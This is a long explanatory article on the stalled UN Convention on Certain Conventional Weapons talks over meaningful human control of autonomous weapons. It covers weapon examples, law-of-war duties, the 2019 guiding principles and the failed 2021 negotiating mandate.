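# The Stalled UN Negotiations on Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapons

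## Autonomous weapons, human control and the Geneva convention

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. States have been discussing in Geneva since 2014 whether international law should require human control over such weapons, but as of December 2026 they have neither a treaty nor an agreement to negotiate one. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave a group of experts two more years to draft an "instrument". They put off deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

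Diplomats call autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Supporters of a treaty want it to guarantee "meaningful human control", meaning that a person should understand, decide on and be able to limit each use of force, not merely approve it formally. How much this would rule out depends a good deal on the type of weapon.

### Three weapons already in use

Autonomy in this sense requires little intelligence. A sensor and a simple rule for matching its readings to a target description are enough. The important distinction is between the decisions people make before the weapon fires and those they leave to the machine.

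The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that many navies mount on their warships as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, its radar searches the sky around the ship, its computer picks out objects whose speed and course match those of an incoming missile, and the gun fires without anyone approving the shot. Navies wanted an automatic gun because a missile skimming the waves leaves the crew only seconds to react. Phalanx fits the definition of an autonomous weapon and has been at sea since around 1980, yet hardly anyone objects to it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, proposed studying Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence to find out why they had caused so little alarm. Part of the reason is probably that the gun stays on its ship, shoots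 at missiles rather than people, and has a crew nearby who can turn it off.

The Israeli-made Harpy is a harder case. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft carrying a warhead, which flies to an area and circles until it detects an air-defence radar signal, then dives onto the source. Its users choose the area and the kind of signal but not the specific radar, and they may not know whether one is there. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats such ignorance as characteristic of autonomous weapons in general, since the user probably will not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Harpy's users know somewhat more because they choose the type of target. The analyst Paul Scharre, whom UNIDIR cites, asked why so few countries had deployed such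 weapons although the technology was fairly easy to get.

In one type of drone familiar from the war in Ukraine, a pilot flies by video link, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Onboard software then tracks the image of that vehicle and steers the drone through the last seconds of flight, when jamming is most likely to cut the radio link. Because a person has picked the target, this is a guided weapon and not an autonomous one on most definitions. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, names Ukraine as a place where armies are now deploying autonomous weapons. Whether this type of drone belongs among them depends on what its software does after losing the vehicle, which nobody can see from the outside. The pilot's choice still governs if the drone flies on and misses, but if the software searches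 for another vehicle of the same shape, the machine has selected a target. A single software update may be enough to change the drone from one behaviour to the other.

These weapons differ in how predictable their targets are, as well as in how much autonomy they have. Phalanx picks its own targets, unlike the drone, but a naval officer can still predict with some confidence what it will shoot at on a given afternoon. With Harpy, the same officer could name only a region and a type of radar.

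### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all three weapons, as it does to any other weapon. Four of its duties come up repeatedly in the Geneva talks.

Distinction is the duty to aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands is no longer a lawful target, although little about his shape or uniform has changed. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), stresses that the judgement often rests on small cues such as tone of voice and body language. For objects, the ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning things like tanks and warships. A bridge or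 a farmhouse becomes a military objective only through an army's use of it, which is much harder to detect with a sensor.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An officer who could lawfully destroy an ammunition truck on an empty road might have to let it go if it pulled up beside a full school bus.

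Precautions are the steps that planners and commanders must take, as far as feasible, to check the target and spare civilians. If an army can hit a depot at midnight with the same military result as at noon, when the market next door is open, it should wait for midnight. The duty continues after the order is given, so a commander who learns that the facts have changed must call off the attack if that is still possible.

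Legal review comes earliest. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they field it. The United States has not joined the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own rules. Government lawyers reviewing a munition like Harpy would want to know, for instance, whether its sensor can tell an air-defence radar from a civilian airport's. Britain carries out such reviews but does not publish them, which *Killer Robots* (2013) criticised. The paper is by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law and is named after the protocol's provision on reviews.

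The sides disagree about whether these duties already require a human to make the decision, and they did so before the Geneva talks began. In 2011 the British defence ministry published a doctrine note, which Article 36 quotes at length, about an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. If the supervisor then authorises an attack, no new legal problem arises. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. This would be "entirely legal", it said, provided that the system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal requirements. But it added that proportionality and distinction would be especially difficult for a machine.

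The group Article 36 thought this naive. Proportionality has no formula. Nobody can say at what point civilian harm outweighs military advantage, and lawyers and governments disagree even about what to weigh. In the group's view, the rule works because particular people have to make a moral judgement, could choose to break the rule, and mostly choose to keep it. It held that a machine applying a threshold makes no such judgement or choice, however good its results.

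The argument is more convincing for proportionality than for distinction. A sensor may recognise a military radar by its signature, but the signal doesn't indicate how to weigh the radar's military value against the lives of people in a clinic across the street. A defender of the ministry could answer that the commander does this weighing beforehand, for the whole area and duration of the search. That seems acceptable for a ten-minute search over open sea, but in a six-hour search over a town the commander has to weigh circumstances that have not yet arisen. Most of the debate about human control is about how far a search may move from the first case towards the second.

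### Where the phrase came from

Concern about losing control over weapons predates the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2010 a group of experts convened in Berlin by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control warned of a loss of human control over the use of lethal force. The subject reached a wider public on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012) released *Losing Humanity*, a fifty-page report that called on governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons" before anyone built them. It argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain killing, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for what they did. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording became a rival to "meaningful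 human control". "Judgment" is a looser word than "control", and "appropriate" leaves the level to whoever applies the directive.

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that in the spring of 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions (an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council), set out many objections to autonomous weapons and called for each state to adopt its own moratorium. Human Rights Watch and IHRC quote his objection that handing the decision to a machine "precludes a moment of deliberation in those cases where it may be feasible". The last clause limits this objection to cases where there is time to deliberate, so it does not apply to Phalanx when a missile is seconds away from a ship.

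The phrase "meaningful human control" came from an April 2013 paper on British policy by Article 36, which UNIDIR credits with coining it. A British minister had just assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but pointed out that it excluded very little. Nobody envisaged a weapon for which no human had set any parameters, so someone who entered a search area and a target type could claim to control whatever followed. Article 36 therefore specified that control must be "meaningful". The group asked for a positive obligation in international law to keep "individual attacks" under meaningful human control, and it supported a ban on weapons that could not meet that obligation.

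Requiring meaningful human control shifted the debate, mostly for the better, from banning a class of machine to placing a duty on the people who use weapons. A ban has to describe the machine, and engineers can build new ones that fall outside any description. The duty applies whatever engineers build, which UNIDIR counted among the idea's strengths a year later. Its weakness is that everyone now had to say what "meaningful" meant.

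### What control consists of

Article 36 named information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability as requirements, but did not regard the list as complete. UNIDIR added time, since "meaningful" might well refer to whether a person has long enough to exercise judgement and stop an attack. Later discussion has tended to cover the power to intervene as well as the action that starts the attack.

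Information means knowing what is in the target area, why a particular object has been identified as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, immediately and later. A Phalanx crew can learn most of this by looking at its own ship and the sky. The people who launch a Harpy know the area only as it was at launch, so they will not find out if an ambulance has since parked beside the radar.

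Human control depends on having time to judge, which is easy to underrate. An operator who has ten seconds to clear each target on a long machine-proposed list will formally have approved every one, but can hardly have thought about any. According to a briefing by Article 36 (2015), control must at least be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

Requiring that a human be able to intervene after launch is difficult, because militaries want autonomy partly for when radio links fail. UNIDIR listed among its open questions how anyone could control a weapon whose communications the enemy had jammed. Gunners are considered to control their guns even though they cannot recall a shell, so human control need not include the ability to call off an attack until the moment of impact. A drone that steers itself for its last few seconds is similar to the shell in this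 respect. Control should be judged by how much time passes between the last human decision and the explosion, and how much can change on the ground in the meantime. Limits on area and duration help keep both small. An early precedent is the 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines, which restricted how long an unanchored mine could stay live.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC rely most heavily on the argument about responsibility. A weapon cannot have criminal intent, and punishing it would be pointless. They argue that a commander who could neither foresee nor prevent what it did would usually escape conviction too, because international criminal law holds commanders liable only if they were able to prevent or punish the crime. No individual would then be criminally liable for an unlawful killing. States would still be responsible for what their weapons do, as the CCW's expert group affirmed in its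 report for 2022, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Human Rights Watch and IHRC propose making control itself a legal duty, so that a commander who uses a weapon without it commits an offence regardless of what the weapon hits.

Article 36 explicitly used "meaningful human control" to mean control over individual attacks. One attack could include several objects, but control would stop being meaningful once a weapon was carrying out a series of attacks that each required a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. UNIDIR noted that by 2014 people were already dropping the reference to individual attacks, and some took the phrase to mean control over the weapon system as a whole, or over its "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. If a whole six-hour mission counts as one attack, a single decision at launch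 covers it and almost any weapon meets the requirement.

Military writers have an older shorthand for human involvement. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for approval before each attack, "on the loop" if it attacks by itself under a supervisor who can stop it, and "out of the loop" if no one can do either. These terms describe where a person stands in the process, but not what the person knows or has time to do. The operator with ten seconds per target is in the loop, and the sailor beside a Phalanx, who has a few seconds to intervene, is on the loop. A mine that launches a torpedo at passing submarines is out of the loop, yet a navy that lays it in a closed stretch of water and limits its active life may have a better idea of what it will hit than the operator with ten seconds does. The terms also leave unclear which decision the loop contains. The pilot of the self-steering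 drone is in the loop when choosing the vehicle and out of it a moment later. This vagueness was one reason UNIDIR preferred to talk about control.

The phrase "meaningful human control" has had serious critics from the start. "Meaningful" is subjective, as UNIDIR conceded, and some people will always say that good design and reliable behaviour are enough control. Scharre made the most awkward point, that many existing weapons nobody objects to would fail one set of minimum standards presented at the first Geneva expert meeting in May 2014. UNIDIR replied that the law of war already uses other terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering". That is true, but courts and military lawyers can work with those terms because states have accepted them as law, and states had not yet accepted this one. Even Human Rights Watch and IHRC, who wanted the phrase in a treaty, thought states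 would need a clear, shared definition before it could serve as a standard.

### How the CCW works

States would have to agree on that definition under the CCW, a treaty adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention itself is a framework with almost no rules on particular weapons. Those rules are in five attached protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after wars. A state that joins must accept at least two of the protocols. Advocates of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons have mostly wanted a sixth.

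A new protocol would bind only the states that chose to accept it, but a government that intends to use autonomous weapons may still want to block one. One likely reason appears in Article 36's 2013 case for a treaty, which argued that a legal ban stigmatises a weapon and so makes states less likely to build and use it, even if they never sign.

The CCW's 128 members, or High Contracting Parties, include most of the countries that matter for autonomous weapons, among them the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine. This is its main attraction over other negotiating forums. According to Digital Watch, the expert group is also open to states outside the convention, international organisations and non-governmental groups, though only the parties take decisions.

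The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. Either meeting can give a group of experts a mandate, which defines the group's task. In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the 2016 review conference they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed the subject since 2017. Until 2026 it worked under discussion mandates. Under the 2023 mandate, which Digital Watch reproduces, the group was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the experts could draft text without any agreement that the result would be law.

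A negotiating mandate is an order to draft an agreement. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal for one. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that an expert group, open to all, negotiate for twenty-five days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The parties would then have had to adopt the draft, and governments would have had to accept it individually under their own constitutions. Under the convention, a protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state consents. That threshold is low, and the difficulty arises much earlier in the process.

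The negotiations have stalled because, by custom, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopt a decision only if no state objects. A government with doubts can stay silent and let a decision pass, but a single objection blocks it, whatever the other 127 parties want. This applies to the mandate, the finished protocol, and every report in between, down to nearly every word. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at the November 2026 conference, the word "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" after Russia refused to accept it.

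There is a case for requiring consensus, because rules that the main military powers have rejected would leave out many of the weapons, and a text adopted by consensus is at least one that those powers did not object to. Consensus does sometimes produce a text, as it did when the GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. But it also lets the most reluctant government decide how much the text can contain, and that government can use procedure as well as argument. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes an example from the annual meeting of November 2024. Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other states restricted the part that observers could play, so delegates who had come to Geneva for three days of formal business held the meeting informally instead.

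## The first expert talks and the eleven principles, 2014 to 2019

The parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons within months of Heyns's call for a moratorium. Simon-Michel, the French ambassador who was to chair their annual meeting in November 2013, consulted other governments and proposed three days of informal talks. The parties agreed on 15 November and added a fourth day, according to *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The experts were to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Later mandates kept this phrase. Some delegations later argued that weapons already in service were not under discussion, a reading that the word "emerging" makes easy.

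Campaigners wanted a ban but settled for talks. In *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*, delivered the day before the decision, Mary Wareham (2013) spoke for 44 organisations in 22 countries. She asked for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, but also backed a mandate that offered only discussion.

Governments first met to discuss autonomous weapons from 13 to 16 May 2014, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014). Simon-Michel's summary listed a ban as one of four ways forward. Several states endorsed a ban, but most wanted to talk more before choosing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*. Many delegations thought "meaningful human control" could be a useful idea, while others wanted to study it further.

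A German ambassador, Michael Biontino, chaired the meetings of 2015 and 2016. More than three-quarters of the convention's then 123 parties attended the 2016 meeting, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, records that the experts at that meeting could agree recommendations by consensus for the review conference in December. The conference created the GGE and, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) shows, tied it to those recommendations. The new group was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explain that states deliberately kept the task broad. After three years of talks, states still disagreed about what the problem was.

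The conference had given the GGE ten days for 2017, but the group met for five, in November. It concluded that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that the human role in using lethal force needed more thought.

### A treaty, a declaration or no new rules

By the following August governments had made definite proposals. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) sorts them into four categories: a treaty, a political declaration, studying how to apply existing law better, and declaring that existing law needed no addition. The last two would have left the law as it was, with no new rules.

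Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the parties order the GGE to draw up a binding agreement that would guarantee "meaningful human control over critical functions" in autonomous weapons. A larger group of states wanted an outright prohibition. Jordan became the twenty-ninth in August 2019, according to *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019), another Reaching Critical Will report. The two aims overlap, but a state could accept a duty to control its weapons and still field many autonomous ones, depending on how the negotiators defined control.

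France and Germany proposed a political declaration in 2017. It would not have been legally binding, but governments would have affirmed that humans make the final decision to use force and keep control over autonomous weapons. A code of conduct and a body to monitor new technology might have followed. Some delegations doubted that non-binding promises would be enough but were willing to accept the declaration as a step towards a protocol.

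Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States strongly opposed any work towards a treaty, a declaration or other new measures, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations. They held that existing law was enough. Britain agreed, but UNA-UK found it more willing to discuss how to guarantee human control in practice.

Under the consensus practice, none of these camps could win. Germany proposed a more modest amendment that would have pointed the group towards an unspecified "Outcome Document". The GGE recommended another ten days of talks on the existing mandate, which the parties cut to seven. The 2019 chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, made up the difference with three days of informal sessions. France complained that these had no interpreters, so some delegations could not follow or speak in their own languages. Portugal added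 one new proposal that year, a non-binding compilation of existing law modelled on the 2008 Montreux Document, which did the same for private military companies.

### Control, judgment and interaction

Supporters of a treaty and supporters of a declaration both needed a term for what people must do. The dispute over that term was well advanced by the time the GGE first met.

The fullest early account of "meaningful human control" was a briefing paper for the April 2016 meeting, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016). It started from the premises that most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who merely presses a fire button when a computer prompts them is not in control. Article 36 had earlier listed information, action and accountability as requirements. Roff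 and Moyes added technology that is predictable, reliable and open to inspection, and the potential for timely intervention. Although Moyes worked for Article 36, which had coined the phrase, he and Roff wrote that "meaningful" served mainly to show that states still had to define the concept together.

The requirements left a lot open. The user had to start the weapon while the information behind the decision was still relevant, which would count against a long search over a town. But "timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and it could come from another machine. A state that signed up to meaningful human control would have accepted a duty before knowing what would breach it. The three treaty sponsors also applied the duty to the weapon's critical functions, whereas Article 36 had applied it to individual attacks.

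The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from its own directive. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (August 2018) explained that "appropriate" was intentionally flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon. For the Phalanx system, for example, less human involvement might be more appropriate. The paper also acknowledged that the directive reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targets.

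They also used the example of the man with the button. In their version, he may have meaningful control over every part of the weapon, but he exercises hardly any judgment if he approves its recommendations by reflex. Roff and Moyes had used almost the same case to show what control excludes. Both sides therefore agreed that reflexive approval is worthless, but each thought the other's term failed to rule it out. UNIDIR pointed out that the 2012 American directive had itself used "human control" in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons.

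The US directive attaches specific requirements to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It calls for realistic testing, trained operators, an interface they can understand, and a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time must stop or ask an operator for further input. This rule on time is stricter than anything the GGE had adopted by 2019, but it is national policy, which the US government can change.

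"Human-machine interaction" commits a state to much less than "human control" does. In 2018 the GGE's chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, showed delegates a diagram of the points at which people deal with a weapon, which they called the "sunrise slide". It eventually ran from political direction before development, through research, testing, training and deployment, to use and later assessment. The diagram was a fair reminder that design affects what an operator can do, but it also allowed a government to count programmers' and testers' work, done years before an attack, as part of the human involvement in that attack. Some delegations argued that spreading control over many stages would not dilute responsibility, because people remain accountable at each one.

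In 2018, delegations discussed an artillery shell that shows how much the choice of phrase matters. Its gunners select only the target area. The shell releases two anti-tank munitions, each of which scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. Each munition attacks a vehicle if it detects one and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can recall the munitions. By then, the shell had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states.

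If control means being able to intervene until the last moment, as several delegations thought, the shell is unacceptable. It probably passes Article 36's test of meaningful control over an individual attack, because the area is small, the search is short and the gunners can know what is there. It passes the American test if the commander had good reason to choose that area. There was also plenty of human-machine interaction before the shell was fired. A munition that had the same sensors but searched for six hours would almost certainly fail Article 36's test, but an American commander could still argue that it passed the American one, and there would still be human-machine interaction.

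Gill also listed the competing terms in columns, which delegates could combine into 192 possible phrases. The columns held four verbs, such as "maintaining" and "ensuring"; six qualifiers, from "meaningful" to "minimum indispensable extent of"; and eight nouns to follow the word "human", including "control", "judgment", "supervision" and "involvement". In the 2018 report, delegations listed several terms instead of choosing one, reaffirming the importance of human "control, supervision, oversight or judgement".

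Even this compromise failed the next year. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and Britain proposed substitutes in 2019, including "human authority" and "human intervention", but most states went on using "human control". In a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU said it wanted a common understanding of the type and degree of control the law required. The final session ended at 3.08 a.m. on 22 August. Acheson reported that the United States, France, Russia and Britain objected to any mention of human control. Acheson campaigns for a ban, but Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin confirm that the final report dropped "human control" as a separate term at American insistence, despite criticism from Brazil and Costa Rica. "Human-machine interaction" replaced it as the general heading.

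France's part in this is hard to explain, because its own proposed declaration would have affirmed human control. Its armed forces minister had also said earlier that year that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine that escaped "any form of human control". Before the session closed, the United States said it was open to discussing the concept in future, and Austria, Germany, Brazil and Chile replied that they expected to do so in 2020.

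### The eleven principles

At the same session, the GGE agreed on the principles for which this period is best known. Ten of them dated from 2018, when the group called them "possible guiding principles" and delegations welcomed them as an "early harvest". In 2019 the group dropped "possible" and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, which became principle (c). The parties adopted the set that November and annexed it to the United Nations' *Final report* (2019).

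Principle (a) affirms that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes's Article 36 paper, *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), remarks that no state had argued otherwise. It also points out that the principles never mention human rights law, which governs much of the use of force outside armed conflict.

Principle (b) states that "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Principle (d) adds that states must ensure accountability, including by operating weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". This is the only phrase in the eleven principles that links humans with the word "control", and it refers to a military hierarchy.

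Principle (c) covers the disputed issue of human control. Under this principle, human-machine interaction can differ in form and can happen at any of several points in a weapon's life, but it should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful. When deciding how much interaction is needed, and of what quality, states should consider "a range of factors", including the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

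Three principles are about care in acquiring weapons. States must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, which international law already requires (e). They should consider safeguards against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation (f), and assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment (g). Moyes thought (g) might be useful beyond autonomous weapons, because governments could assess harms that the law of war does not count.

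The other four principles set limits on the debate. States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law (h), a point that came mainly from the United States. They should not describe the weapons as if they were persons (i). Moyes welcomed this because opponents of autonomous weapons often speak of machines failing to judge proportionality, when that duty belongs to people. Any measures should not hamper peaceful technology (j). Finally, the CCW is "an appropriate framework" for the subject (k), though not necessarily the only one.

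The principles did settle that humans are responsible for an attack, so a government that had adopted them could hardly blame the software for an unlawful killing. Moyes still saw a gap, because an army can hold a commander accountable under its own rules even if the weapon had so much scope that the commander could not reasonably be responsible for what it hit.

None of the eleven principles requires a minimum level of human control. For example, a government might want to send a loitering munition over a town for six hours to attack anything resembling a military vehicle. It would satisfy principles (b) and (d) to (g) if its lawyers had reviewed the weapon, its engineers had tested it and secured it against hackers, and a named colonel would answer for the mission. The principles don't limit the mission's area or duration, or require the colonel to check again before each attack. Principle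 (c) would prohibit the mission only if existing law did, and states disagreed about whether existing law requires a human decision at that stage. The United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), the chair's own summary, records that delegations had no shared understanding of human control and would still need to define its type and degree, whether they produced a treaty or a declaration.

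### A common floor or a substitute for rules

Many participants nevertheless saw the principles as a first basic agreement. The ICRC (2019) welcomed the addition of principle (c). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had welcomed the first ten that October, while reminding states that "more work remains to be done", as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin saw significant progress in the three years of GGE talks because states had come to agree that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited. The text supports a weaker version of this view, since its opening lines present the principles as guidance for the group's continued work. Moyes disliked much of the text but called principle (c) a useful "placeholder".

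The case that the principles substituted for rules rests on how governments used them. In September 2019, before the CCW had adopted the principles, the foreign ministers of France, Germany and other countries endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons with all eleven attached. Moyes observed that this allowed France and Germany to say they had delivered their political declaration, although it contained nothing new. It also left out part of the 2017 proposal, which would have affirmed that humans keep control over autonomous weapons. The ministers instead asked that such weapons be grounded in international law and "state-control", which a state can have over its arsenal without anyone controlling a particular attack.

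Human Rights Watch (2020) protested a year later that the principles "were never intended to be an end in themselves". Acheson went further, arguing that the states already developing these weapons were using the talks to avoid restrictions and that two more years of discussion suited them. The documents cannot prove this claim about motive, but they do show that the wording on human control became weaker between 2018 and 2019, while the list of principles grew longer. The principles therefore set a minimum standard for responsibility but hardly any for control.

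The parties left room to build on the eleven principles. In November 2019, after a long argument, they widened the GGE's mandate from clarifying and considering "aspects of the normative and operational framework" to developing them as well. Russia had objected that only the review conference could change the mandate. It was also alone in opposing thirty days of meetings over the next two years. It cited the convention's poor finances and wanted twenty. The parties settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021, when the GGE was due to bring its recommendations to the next review conference.

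## The failed negotiating mandate of 2021 and the 2023 compromise

The pandemic disrupted the GGE's work for more than a year. According to Digital Watch, the group finished its 2020 session only in April 2021, without a substantive report. It then met for twenty days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year, to prepare recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 13 December. The group's mandate expired that month, so the parties had to decide whether the talks would continue and what their purpose would be.

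Supporters of a treaty had some reason for hope. In May 2021, the ICRC called for binding rules on certain types and uses of autonomous weapons. A UN report that year also said that an autonomous Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had probably targeted retreating fighters in Libya's civil war.

### The chair's draft

The Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, who chaired the group in 2021, proposed that the parties first adopt a political declaration recording the group's progress, then give the GGE a new mandate leading to an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". Bruun gives the fullest account of the plan in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the SIPRI yearbook. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), the task for 2022 would be to "negotiate an instrument".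 The draft did not specify that the instrument would be a treaty.

Pecsteen based the content on the position of France and Germany, which wanted to ban "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that degrees of autonomy could separate unlawful weapons from lawful ones. Phalanx, for example, fires without human approval, yet few people worry about it. Most delegations preferred to regulate weapons according to how armies use them, and delegations increasingly agreed that weapons incapable of lawful use should be prohibited. This combination of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest became known as the two-tier approach.

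The group made no more progress on human control. A majority wanted the term in the recommendations, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those opposed. The ICRC proposed that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, and never people. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether such limits were legally feasible.

### Who asked for negotiations and who refused

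Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Sierra Leone (speaking for eleven delegations) and Namibia (speaking for the African Group) wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails as a handful of states* (2021) counted 68 states in favour of a legal instrument, at best a narrow majority of the convention's roughly 125 parties at the time. China also supported a binding agreement, but *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reported that campaigners doubted its sincerity. China defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that a ban would not have covered much of the equipment it was developing.

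Accounts differ on who blocked the mandate. Stop Killer Robots named the United States, Britain, India and Russia. Kahn added Israel to the opponents of binding limits, and The Japan Times (2021) grouped Japan with the United States. All of these governments had warned against new binding rules, but their objections to the chair's draft were not all the same, and Bruun's account makes it possible to distinguish them.

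Russia rejected the draft entirely and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged. The United States, which was promoting a non-binding code of conduct, objected more narrowly. It worried that the word "instrument" suggested a treaty, and held that a mandate should not prejudge the outcome. The United States, India and Turkey also argued that the draft declaration went beyond what the group had agreed, and that any declaration should rest on earlier consensus such as the eleven principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that merely repeating the principles would ignore the progress since then.

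Pecsteen asked delegations to accept some "constructive ambiguity", but they refused. On 8 December, the last day, they cut the report to a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that "no consensus was reached" on how to reflect their discussions. The text meant for the declaration became a chair's summary, which carried less weight, and the group recommended no mandate.

The review conference therefore had to find one within a week. Diplomats worked out a text in closed consultations, and the parties adopted it at the end of the conference, although it fell well short of what most of them had wanted.

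| | Asked for | Obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "negotiate an instrument" | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| Subject | "the regulation of weapons systems" | "the normative and operational framework" |
| Declaration on progress so far | Yes, as a first step | No |
| Meeting time in 2022 | 15 or 20 days, for most delegations | 10 days |

The phrase "possible measures" was very broad. The mandate required the group to take account of the convention's existing protocols, so it allowed a draft protocol, but it also allowed a manual or a list of good practices. Kahn reported that the American representative called it "a dream mandate" for all countries because it ruled out no particular outcome. Austria disliked it for much the same reason. *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021) reported Austria's warning that such a broad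 task invited protracted discussion, and its remark that "the logic of something being better than nothing is not very convincing".

Austria and its allies still accepted the text. They could have blocked it too, but if the mandate had lapsed, they would have lost the only forum where they were discussing a treaty with the main military powers. Their opponents had less to lose from a veto because they wanted no new rules. Sixteen governments, among them Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil and South Africa, could do little more than protest. They said in a joint statement that states should use a veto "responsibly and seldom", after exhausting every alternative.

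Some campaigners began to look outside the convention. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International told Kahn that supporters of a ban should start a parallel process without a consensus rule, and suggested the UN General Assembly as one place to try.

### A lost session and a thin report

The GGE met again on 7 March 2022, chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine eleven days earlier, objected to the agenda. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) does not name the objector, but it records that the group met informally from 9 March and adopted its agenda only on 25 July, when the second session opened. Damico continued the discussion through informal meetings in April and June.

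The group formally discussed the proposals on 25 and 26 July and spent most of the week on the wording of its report. The parties had told the group to "elaborate" measures, and it reported that it had "discussed the elaboration" of them. The conclusions fill four paragraphs. One lists the options that delegations had put forward, from a treaty to no further legal measures, without choosing between them. The others mostly repeat the mandate and existing law, for example that people who plan attacks must obey the law of war.

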